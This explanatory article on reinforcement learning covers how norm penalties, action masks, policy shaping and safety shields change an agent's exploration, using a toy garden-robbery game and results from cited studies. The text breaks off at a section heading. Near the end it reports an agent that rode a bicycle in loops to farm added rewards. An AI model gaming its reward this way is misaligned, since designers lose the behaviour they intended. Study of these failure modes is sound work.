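# How norm penalties and action masks change what a learning agent explores

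## Trial-and-error learning and the points where a norm can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The agent tries different actions without being given worked answers, and over many attempts it comes to favour those that earned rewards. The reward usually measures little besides progress at a task, which is a problem for anyone who cares how the agent makes that progress. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, annotated old text adventures for moral content and found a game that rewards the player for killing a lizard in a gruesome way.

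Two obvious ways to make an agent respect everyday norms are to block the actions that violate them or to penalize those actions. Either can be applied while the agent is still learning. Because the agent learns from its own actions, a rule that changes how it acts also changes what it learns from. The size of this effect depends on the learning method and the rule.

### How the agent learns

In a made-up example game, a treasure worth 10 lies in a chest in a stranger's garden. The agent starts at the gate, which it can open. In the garden it finds a key, and if it takes the key, it reaches the chest, which it can force open. At each of these three points it can instead walk away, which ends the game with no reward.

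The three situations (at the gate, in the garden, at the chest) are the *states*, and the things the agent can do in them are its *actions*. The *reward* is 10 for forcing the chest and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. One play from start to finish is an *episode*.

The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

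G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours quick success. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and to 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues to the next step. In the treasure game with γ = 0.9, going all the way from the gate gives a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, because two unrewarded steps come before the reward of 10.

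A *Q-value* is such a number for a single choice. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For an agent that carries on to the treasure, forcing the chest has a Q-value of 10, taking the key 9 and opening the gate 8.1. Walking away has a Q-value of 0 in every state.

At the start the agent knows none of this. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, begins with guesses (say, 0 throughout) and corrects them after every step:

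Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent lands in, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and η is the learning rate. With η = 1, the value of forcing the chest jumps from 0 to 10 the first time the agent does it. The values for taking the key and opening the gate stay at 0, because the highest value in the next state was still 0 when the agent took those steps. The next time it takes the key, that value becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. Only after that can the value of opening the gate rise to 8.1. The reward affects the values of earlier actions one step at a time, and only when the agent takes those actions again.

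If an agent never tries an action, its estimate of that action's value stays at the initial guess. Murphy notes that an agent that stores its values in a table needs data on every pair of state and action to learn the best policy, since one entry carries no information about another. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an extreme case, in which the agent either acts or does nothing on each round. It sees only the reward of the option it chose, so it cannot "learn by abstaining".

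There are exceptions. Some methods, such as Q-learning, can learn from steps that another policy chose, including human demonstrations. And when a neural network replaces the table, experience in one state also changes the agent's behaviour in similar states. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that, for methods which adjust the policy directly, the updates carry no direct signal about unvisited states. The policy in those states changes only through parameters they share with visited ones, and the paper's suppression theorem shows that this change can be for the worse.

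### Where the agent spends its time

Since so much depends on which states the agent visits, it helps to have a measure of it. The *visitation distribution* of a policy is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

where the sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. In words: let the agent run, and at each step stop the clock with probability 1 − γ. Then d(s) is the chance of finding the agent in state s when the clock stops. The factor 1 − γ makes the chances add up to 1. Early states count for more than late ones, just as early rewards do.

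For the treasure game with γ = 0.9, three simple policies give these values:

| State | Flips a coin each time | Always goes on | Always walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the gate | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| In the garden | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0 |
| At the chest | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Game over | 0.835 | 0.729 | 0.900 |

The "game over" row is large because the games are short and the formula keeps counting after they end. The zeros matter more, and Zabounidis and colleagues use them to divide states into visited (d(s) > 0) and unvisited (d(s) = 0). The coin-flipping agent is rarely at the chest but will collect plenty of experience there over enough episodes, while the agent that always walks away will collect none, however long it trains.

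### Three ways to explore

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can settle on walking away before it has ever seen the garden, so designers add some randomness to its choices.

The simplest rule is ε-greedy. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one it rates highest. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the lower-rated action with probability 0.1 × ½ = 0.05, whether it rates that action slightly lower or far lower. The rule therefore rarely produces long sequences of lower-rated actions. If the agent currently rates walking away highest in all three states, it forces the chest in 0.05³ = 0.000125 of its episodes, or one in 8,000.

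Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, accounts for the gap between Q-values by making each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how evenly probability is spread across actions. With τ = 1 and Q-values of 4 and 6, the lower-rated action has probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁶) = 0.12. With values of 4.9 and 5.1 it has probability 0.45, and with 1 and 9 only about 0.0003. An ε-greedy agent would give it 0.05 in all three cases. Lowering an action's estimated value by a few points can therefore almost eliminate it from a softmax agent's experience, while an ε-greedy agent still tries it occasionally.

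An entropy bonus suits methods that adjust the action probabilities directly. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. *Learning-Driven Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the usual formula, H = −Σ p log p, which for two actions comes to 0.69 (in natural logarithms) at an even split and 0.20 at 95 to 5. The designer adds a multiple of H to what the agent maximises. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus for the even split is 0.1 × (0.69 − 0.20) ≈ 0.05 larger than for the lopsided one. In a one-step choice, this makes the even split better overall only if the actions differ in value by less than about 0.11. The bonus can also pull the agent away from its original objective, and *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions fading it out during training as one remedy.

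None of these rules depends on what kind of action the agent is choosing. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions", and these methods also don't distinguish theft from other actions.

### What a norm model does, and where it can act

A norm model is a learned classifier that scores how acceptable an action is by everyday social or moral standards. Hendrycks and colleagues built theirs by further training RoBERTa-large, a language model, on everyday scenarios from a benchmark of moral judgements. They put the agent's typed command into a short sentence, such as "I take the key.", and the model scores how immoral the action is. The model receives only this sentence, so its score can't account for whose key it is. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the action is flagged.

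Suppose the norm model in the treasure game flags opening the gate, taking the key and forcing the chest, but not walking away. In each state, the agent then has one flagged action and one unflagged action, walking away, which ends the episode with nothing.

The flag can affect four points in the cycle: the list of candidate actions, the set of permitted actions, the choice among them, and the reward.

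The agent chooses from a list of candidate actions. In a board game, the rules determine that list. In a text game, the player can type almost anything, so the agent that Hendrycks and colleagues used relies on GPT-2, a language model further trained on human walkthroughs, to propose plausible commands. A norm can enter here through the model's training examples or through a filter on its output. If "open gate" is left off the list, the agent can't consider it.

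Alternatively, the list stays as it is and an action mask strikes out the flagged items. In the formula that Zabounidis and colleagues use, the policy gives each action a raw score z, and the mask ν is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) ν(s, a) / Σⱼ exp(z_j) ν(s, j)

Masking gives forbidden actions zero probability and divides the total among the permitted ones. A shield, which checks actions against a safety condition, can also work as a mask. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the shield once before training and then supplies a yes-or-no mask at every step. Other shields act after the agent has chosen. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield leaves a permitted action unchanged and replaces a forbidden one with the highest-valued permitted action.

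Results about masks do not carry over directly to norms, because much of the work on masking concerns *invalid* actions, such as opening a door where there is none. Zabounidis and colleagues assume that an invalid action always does worse than some valid alternative. That is plainly true in the door example, so the agent loses nothing by never trying the action. The assumption can fail for flagged actions, which in the treasure game are the only ones that earn a reward.

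Policy shaping applies the norm when the agent chooses an action. The agent subtracts a fixed amount from the Q-value of each flagged action before comparing its options, but leaves the stored Q-values unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues subtract 10, which in their games "effectively bans" the action. At the treasure gate that gives 8.1 − 10 = −1.9, against 0 for walking away, so a greedy agent walks away. At the chest it gives 10 − 10 = 0, a tie. Whether a subtraction bans an action therefore depends on how large the rewards are.

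A reward penalty comes last, after the agent has acted. In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues took 0.5 off the reward for each immoral action. Three such penalties would lower the return from the treasure run to 8.1 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 6.7, and the robbery would still be well worth it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the late timing helps because the consequences are visible by then, and sometimes only the consequences show that an action was wrong. The drawback is that an agent that learns a norm through penalties has to break it first. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes a similar problem for an agent without a shield, which has to act in order to record that an action may lead somewhere unsafe.

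Adding terms to the reward is an old technique called reward shaping, usually used to speed up learning without changing the goal. Murphy describes a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. In this form, the added term must equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, so that the additions cancel along the way. A norm penalty is meant to change the best policy, which in the treasure game is robbery without the penalty, so it cannot take this form.

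### A rule about conduct is also a rule about data

A strict enough norm at any of the four points of entry produces an agent that walks away at the gate, but agents that behave alike may have learned very different things. An agent trained under a mask still has its initial guesses, all zeros, in its table for the garden and the chest. One that was penalised until robbery stopped being worthwhile may have stood at the chest hundreds of times. If the constraint is removed or the game changes a little, the two could behave quite differently.

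García and Fernández found this overlap when they classified the literature on safe reinforcement learning. They divide the methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores, but they concede that the second group contains the first, because an agent with a different objective also explores differently. Shields that update themselves from the agent's experience have a similar difficulty, because they need data on actions they currently block. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that this forces a trade-off between safety and exploration.

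Research on this conflict is called *safe exploration*, and it began with the problem of preventing damage to machines. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defined safety in terms of states and transitions that can lead to damage. The four researchers, all at Siemens, tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. The method includes a backup policy for steering out of critical states.

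Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, focus on mistakes that an agent cannot undo. Standard exploration methods assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot fly back to where it started after a crash. They therefore call a policy safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return home with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check.

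Even a small risk of permanent loss adds up. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of a delivery robot choosing between two routes. The short route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. On the short route, the robot completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total after about 2,000 steps.

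*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration among the research problems in AI safety, still focusing on this sort of harm, where a badly chosen action may destroy or trap the agent. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably extended the idea to norms, arguing that an agent should not have to learn by trial and error that murder is bad. Liaw and Plaut identify the basic obstacle as learning that an action is catastrophic without trying it. If one of two untried actions is boundlessly good and the other boundlessly bad, the agent can only guess between them unless it has further information or makes an assumption. A norm model supplies such information because it draws on human judgements in text instead of the agent's own mistakes.

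The comparison with broken robots fails in one respect. A crash ends the robot's experience, so a robot that avoids crashing sees more of the world. In experiments that included a Martian terrain problem, Moldovan and Abbeel found that their safe method explored better than the standard ones. At the stranger's gate, however, the flagged action leads to new states and the unflagged one ends the episode, so an agent that avoids the flagged action sees less.

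## How blocking actions changes the states an agent can reach

An action mask works on one choice at a time. Suppose an agent in a text game is at a market stall with four possible commands, and its neural network has scored each one.

| Command | Score | Probability without a mask | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal an apple (flagged) | 2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Ask the price | 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
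| Look around | 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Leave | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Without a mask, the agent takes the exponential of each command's score, divides each result by the sum of all four (13.8) and draws a command at random with the resulting probabilities. The mask sets the exponential for stealing to zero before the division, so the agent never tries stealing, which had been its most likely command. The sum falls to 6.4, and the other three commands share the whole probability in the same proportions as before, so asking the price is still 2.7 times as likely as leaving.

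### Deleting arrows from the state graph

A game can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. A mask deletes the arrows of flagged actions. The states that remain reachable can be found by marking the starting state, then marking every state that a remaining arrow leads to from a marked state, and repeating until no new states turn up. The agent can never visit an unmarked state, whichever exploration rule it uses and however long it trains.

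In the treasure game, walking away is the only unflagged action, so the agent can reach only the gate and the end of the game, and it can't get the reward of 10. Flagging the gate alone would have the same effect, because no other arrow leads into the garden. One flag early in a game can cut the agent off from every state behind it, including states where it would have done nothing wrong.

Suppose the mask also permits the agent to ring the bell, and the owner responds by offering a reward of 4, which the agent can accept on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the masked agent can now earn a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, compared with 8.1 for the robbery, so the mask lowers its best return by 4.5. If the owner offered the full 10, ringing the bell would return 9, which is more than the robbery, and the mask would not lower the agent's best return at all.

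An agent that learns Q-values needs the mask in its update as well as in its choice of action. The Q-learning update uses the highest value in the next state, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) restricts that maximum to permitted actions. Suppose a mask forbids only forcing the chest, and the agent's initial guesses are all 5. The agent never forces the chest, so that guess stays at 5. If the maximum includes it, the value of taking the key settles at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and that of opening the gate at 4.05. The agent then goes to the chest in every game for a reward it can't collect. With the restricted maximum, both values correctly fall to 0.

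### When the mask speeds up the search

A mask can make success more likely in a game whose solution never needs a flagged action. Suppose an agent must make five correct choices in a row. Each choice is among four actions, only one of which is right, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. An agent choosing at random succeeds with probability (1/4)⁵, or once in 1,024 attempts. If the mask removes two wrong actions at every step, the probability rises to (1/2)⁵, or once in 32. The advantage grows quickly with the length of the game. With ten choices, the agent succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts without the mask and once in 1,024 with it.

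This advantage disappears if the norm model flags even one of the five right actions. The mask then blocks that action, so the agent never succeeds, no matter how many wrong actions the mask has removed elsewhere.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, measured the benefit of shielding in small grid worlds where the agent is unsure of its position or surroundings. Their shield masks actions that could lead to disaster. In a maze of traps, an agent acting at random without the shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. A learning agent with the shield therefore received the reward far more often and learned much faster.

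The gain was small in another task, where the agent has to reach a door while evading a faster robot. An agent acting at random reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it, and the shield barely improved the trained agent. The shield seldom blocked an action in this task, and the actions it did block would rarely have led to a collision. Blocking bad actions also doesn't guide the agent towards the goal.

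### The masked policy gradient

Many modern agents adjust their action scores directly using a policy gradient, which estimates how the return would change if each score rose a little. For years, researchers who built game-playing agents masked impossible moves and mentioned it only in passing. Huang and Ontañón (2020) asked in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* whether the gradient is still correct when something outside the network restricts its choices.

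Their example has four actions with equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the update raises the first action's score and lowers the others. If the third action is invalid and the mask removes it, the other three have probabilities of 0.33 each, and the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), which leaves the third action's score unchanged.

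Updating the network with the masked probabilities gives a valid policy gradient. In any given state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a large negative constant, such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability practically zero. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the standard policy gradient theorem requires.

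The policy update has to use the masked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón also tried a "naive" version that chose actions with the mask but computed the gradient without it. It often scored well, but its policy changed drastically from one update to the next, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct version.

The proof guarantees progress towards a good policy for the game with the flagged arrows deleted. At the treasure gate, walking away has a probability of 1 under the mask, so the gradient for its score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the agent has nothing to learn there.

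### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón then compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earns 1 point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to base. To act, the agent selects a square of the map and then an order for the unit there. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest, so the share of invalid selections grows with the map.

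One group of agents trained with a mask on the choice of unit and attack target. The mask was partial, so these agents could still give a unit an impossible order. Other agents trained without a mask and lost 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for every invalid action. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs. For the penalized agents, the table shows the 0.01 penalty, which gave the best return of the three on every map.

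| Map | Return with mask | Return with penalty | First reward with mask (share of training) | First reward with penalty (share of training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 0.07% | 0.51% |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 1.57% |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 0.08% | 0.44% |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.07% | 1.92% |

On the largest map, the masked agents found their first reward after about 350 steps and the penalised agents after about 9,600. The masked agents solved the task every time, though the share of training they needed rose from 9% on the smallest map to 18% on the largest. The penalised agents solved only the smallest map. On the larger maps, they almost never selected an invalid unit by the end of training, but they had not learned to harvest. With a penalty of 1 point, the agents earned nothing even on the smallest map.

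The suppression theorem of Zabounidis and colleagues is one possible explanation for this kind of failure. In their example, an agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". That action is invalid in the corridor, so each update there lowers its score. Because the policy uses shared parameters, the action's score at the staircase also falls before the agent has ever been there. With n actions, the probability of descending on first arrival is at most e^(−K)/n, where K is the total suppression from all earlier updates. For four actions and K = 5, that is less than 0.002, compared with 0.25 at the start. An entropy bonus keeps the probability above a minimum but doesn't remove the problem. Masking the action in the corridor does remove it, because the action's gradient there is then zero.

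The argument could apply to norms. An agent penalised for stealing a key from a stranger's garden might become reluctant to pick up keys anywhere, even at home, where taking one is harmless. A mask that applied only in the garden would not change the score. But the strategy-game results are weaker evidence for norm masks than they look, because of what the mask removed.

### Impossible moves and forbidden ones

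If an agent orders a nonexistent unit to move, nothing happens. On the state graph, such an action is an arrow from a state back to itself. Deleting these arrows can't make any state unreachable. It only saves the agent from wasting steps, so masking invalid actions is an improvement with almost no downside when someone knows the rules of the game.

A flagged action usually leads to another state, as opening the stranger's gate does. Removing that transition can make part of the state graph unreachable, possibly including the goal. Zabounidis and colleagues also class unsafe actions as useless, which is fair for stepping into lava but not for a theft that earns the agent reward.

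Even when the goal remains reachable, the permitted route may be too long, as happened in a refuelling task that Carr and colleagues studied. A rover has to cross a small grid from one corner to the other without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. It has only noisy information about its position and battery, and the effects of its moves are uncertain. The shield allows only actions after which the rover can still avoid disaster and reach the goal with certainty, given unlimited time. When the rover strays too far from a charging station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge, so it may need several attempts to get across.

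With very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal. The unshielded rover risked running out of energy and in many cases got across in under 13 steps. It violated the safety condition but earned more reward. The difference faded as episodes got longer, because a shielded rover with enough attempts eventually crosses by luck.

Their shield guarantees that the agent can eventually reach the goal, but doesn't limit how many steps that takes. In practice, the agent can only reach states that are close enough to get to before the episode ends, so a mask can put the goal out of reach by making the route too long, even if the graph still contains a path to it. A mask built from a norm model lacks even the shield's guarantee, because nobody has checked that it leaves any permitted route to the goal.

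### When every action is flagged

Suppose the agent has promised its only spare ticket to two friends, and both have come to collect it. Any command that gives the ticket to one friend breaks the promise to the other, and keeping the ticket breaks both promises. If the norm model flags every available command, the mask formula divides zero by zero.

Software may hide the problem when every action is masked. A program may mask an action by replacing its score with −100,000,000. If it does this to all the actions, their scores are equal and the mask no longer blocks any of them. The agent then picks at random, so the worst violation is as likely as the mildest.

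Shield designers try to prevent such situations by looking ahead. Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it may lead to also offers a safe action, and so on until the end of the episode. An agent that starts in a safe state then always has a safe option. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield can block every action if it only avoids bad states and doesn't also require that the goal stay reachable. A norm model that scores one sentence at a time doesn't look ahead, so it could allow both of the conflicting promises, one after the other.

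The agent therefore needs a fallback, and the obvious one is to permit the least bad action. If the threshold is 0.5 and the three available actions have violation scores of 0.93, 0.71 and 0.55, the agent takes the one with 0.55. This restores one arrow at each dead end of the graph, but the agent does not explore there because it takes that action with probability 1. The mask also no longer guarantees that the agent never takes a flagged action. For example, an agent locked in a room where its only available action is to force open a chest will do so. The quality of the choice depends on how well the norm model ranks violations against each other, which is harder than distinguishing theft from asking the price.

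Always allowing one harmless action, such as waiting, avoids the violation, but the agent may then wait until the episode ends. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar result of excessive caution, in which a car stays parked at the side of the road forever.

### Replacing an action after the agent has chosen it

A shield that acts after the agent proposes an action can change an unsafe proposal in one of two ways. *Replacement* substitutes a permitted action, chosen at random or fixed in advance. *Projection* substitutes the permitted action closest to the proposal, so a proposed speed of 40 becomes 30 where the limit is 30. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds and steering angles but is hard to define for commands such as "steal an apple".

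At the market stall, these methods lead to different behaviour even though they all prevent the theft:

| Command | Mask | Random replacement | Fixed replacement ("leave") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal an apple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the price | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Look around | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Leave | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Random replacement splits the 0.53 probability of stealing equally among the permitted commands, which makes the agent more likely to try commands it rates poorly. Fixed replacement gives all of it to leaving. The agent can reach the same states in both cases, but it visits them at very different rates, and under fixed replacement it will learn much less about the market. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection also biases experience, concentrating it at the edge of the permitted range, because it moves every excessive proposal there.

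The learner also has to record what happened. When the shield substitutes an action, there are two the learner could record, the one the agent proposed and the one it took. Suppose the agent at the treasure gate proposes opening it, and the shield makes it walk away. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to store this event. The table shows how each changes the agent's Q-values, with a learning rate of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 where one applies.

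| Record | Q-value of opening the gate | Q-value of walking away |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 0 | Unchanged |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | −0.5 | Unchanged |
| The action carried out | Unchanged | 0 |
| The penalised proposal and the action carried out | −0.5 | 0 |

If the agent records the action it proposed, it learns that opening the gate ends the game, which is true only while the shield is there. If it records the action the shield substituted, it learns correctly what walking away does but learns nothing about opening the gate, so it may keep proposing to open it. Recording the substituted action also causes problems for algorithms that assume their data came from their current policy, because the shield selected that action.

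Krasowski and colleagues tested these methods on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a small quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions, with five algorithm variants and ten runs of each. On the drone task, unshielded agents still committed some violations after their performance had levelled off, while shielded agents committed none. Random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and needed fewer interventions than projection. Recording the agent's proposed action with a penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, and agents trained this way outperformed the average unshielded agent.

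The ranking is weak evidence about masks in text games. Three of the five variants used continuous actions, for which the researchers had to invent a masking method that could handle only box-shaped sets of permitted actions. They found that masking performs well when the actions form a list, as the commands in a text game do.

### Action aliasing

The penalty helps with a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls *action aliasing*: several forbidden actions lead to the same permitted one, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

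Suppose a car has a speed limit of 30 on a road where the best speed for the task is 25. If the agent proposes 60, the car drives at 30. Proposing 59 or 61 leads to the same speed and the same reward. The agent's estimated values are therefore flat above the limit, so nothing in its experience favours lower proposals, and it can stay at 60 without discovering that 25 is better. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic", where the critic is the part of the agent that estimates values. A less accurate critic can help, since its errors may leave some slope for the agent to follow.

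The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposed action − permitted action)²

With w = 0.01, the penalty for proposing 60 is 0.01 × 30² = 9, while the penalty for proposing 59 is 8.41. The penalty now pushes the agent to lower its proposals until they reach 30, and from there the task reward leads it to 25.

Markgraf and colleagues tried penalties of different weights on four tasks, training each agent seven times. The table gives the average returns for A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions from a learned distribution. Returns closer to zero are better.

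| Task | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −177 | −33 | −25 | −114 | −156 |
| Balancing a quadrotor | −66 | −50 | −53 | −50 | −52 |
| Managing a building's energy | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| Reaching a goal behind obstacles | −19 | −22 | −41 | −50 | −56 |

The penalty helped a great deal in the balancing tasks, where the safe region surrounds the position the agent is supposed to hold. On the quadrotor task with w = 1, it also cut corrections from 200 to 64 per episode. But the pendulum results depended heavily on the weight and varied widely between runs. With TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, the penalty made the pendulum results worse at every weight.

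In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the agent and its goal, so the best permitted route passes close to forbidden areas. A2C performed worse on this task with every penalty than without one. The penalty was meant to reduce the safeguard's interventions, but at the two highest weights they rose from 57 to 100 per episode. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the difficulty of balancing the task against safety and partly to how well A2C already performed without help.

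They also tested a version that builds the projection into the policy, so the learner can calculate how a change in its proposal would change the action carried out. Aliasing appears here too. Above the speed limit, the calculated effect of a small change is exactly zero. With TD3, this version did worse than ordinary projection on three of the four tasks until they added terms that penalise large corrections. It then usually matched or beat ordinary projection, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

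Text games have a simple form of the same problem. If a shield replaces stealing, threatening the seller and smashing the stall with leaving, all four commands have the same outcome. A fixed penalty would separate the three violations from leaving but not from each other. The penalty could instead depend on the norm model's score, in place of distance, so that worse violations receive larger penalties, although neither group of researchers tried this. The navigation result is a reason for caution, because a norm that forbids the shortest way to the goal affects the agent much as that obstacle does.

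## How penalties change which actions get tried

A penalty leaves every transition in the state graph. An agent that loses points for stealing can still steal, so it can reach every state that an unrestricted agent can. But it may visit some of those states so rarely that, within any realistic amount of training, the penalty works like a mask.

Reward penalties and policy shaping have similar formulas:

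- Reward penalty: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · 1[flagged]
- Policy shaping: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · 1[flagged]

The term 1[flagged] equals 1 for a flagged action and 0 for any other, and λ is the size of the penalty. R′ replaces the reward in the Q-learning update, so the penalty becomes part of what the agent learns. The agent uses Q′ only to choose an action.

### Before the action or after it

Suppose λ = 2 in the treasure game, and the agent initially estimates every action's value as 0. Under policy shaping, opening the gate has an adjusted value of −2 on the first visit, compared with 0 for walking away. Under a reward penalty, both actions start at 0, so the agent is as likely to open the gate as to leave. It has to open the gate and receive the penalty before its estimate for that action falls to −2.

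The two methods also differ once the agent knows about the treasure. The table shows the agent's values at that point, calculated with γ = 0.9. The agent compares them with 0, the value of walking away.

| Action | Reward penalty of 2 | Policy shaping with 2 | Reward penalty of 5 | Policy shaping with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 2.7 | 6.1 | −5 | 3.1 |
| Take the key | 5.2 | 7 | −0.5 | 4 |
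| Force the chest | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Reward penalties and policy shaping have the same effect at the chest, because only one violation is left, but they differ at the gate. Q-learning passes a reward penalty back to earlier states just as it passes back the reward for the treasure, so with a penalty of 2 the value of opening the gate includes all three penalties. Policy shaping subtracts only the penalty for the current action. With λ = 5, an agent under a reward penalty leaves the gate shut, while an agent under policy shaping robs the stranger as soon as it knows what is in the chest.

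Policy shaping penalizes only the immediate action, so it can also fail to discourage an action that breaks no norm itself but makes a later violation unavoidable. In the ticket example, the agent promises its only spare ticket to two friends, after which every command breaks a promise. With a reward penalty of 2 and no other rewards, the agent learns that the second promise is worth 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 and stops making it. Under policy shaping, the second promise keeps its value of 0 because the norm model doesn't flag promises. When the agent later has to choose between two equally bad commands, subtracting 2 from both doesn't change which one it prefers.

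A large enough reward outweighs a fixed penalty of either kind. To avoid this, the agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) keeps two sets of Q-values, one for reward and one for expected violations. In each state it narrows its options to those with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of them. It gives distant violations full weight, so when it decides whether to make the promise, it can account for breaking it later. At the stranger's gate it would walk away no matter how valuable the treasure was, as a masked agent would.

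The comparison between changing rewards and changing choices is older than norm models. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, studied it with human feedback. A person watched an agent and pressed buttons to approve or disapprove of its behaviour, and a model learned to predict these signals. They then added the predictions either to the reward or, in a method they call "action biasing", to the Q-values when the agent chose an action. They used two standard control tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a moving cart.

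Action biasing beat the same learner without feedback on both tasks. The altered reward helped on the car task but made no significant difference on the pole task, even at the best strength Knox and Stone tried. They conclude that feedback works better the more directly it affects the agent's choices, and worse the more it interferes with the value updates. An altered reward influences exploration only after it has distorted the agent's value estimates.

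The result doesn't settle which method is better for norms. The human feedback was advice on how to earn the task reward, and the researchers judged success by that reward alone. They also reduced the feedback's influence after each episode. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) makes this fading central to its method. The advice's bias on the agent's choices shrinks to zero, so it can't change the best policy in the long run. In their experiments, agents reached the best policy even when the advice was misleading. For the same reason, if the advice were a norm against theft and the best policy were a robbery, the agent would end up stealing.

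An added reward that doesn't fade can change the best policy permanently. Behboudian and colleagues recount how an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra rewards along the way and learned to ride in a loop, collecting them repeatedly. The form of added reward that Murphy describes avoids this because the additions cancel out. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. A flat penalty for violations is such a change, but it doesn't always alter the best policy. With a penalty of 2, robbing the stranger is still the best policy, though the penalty has a large effect.

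### The odds of finding the treasure

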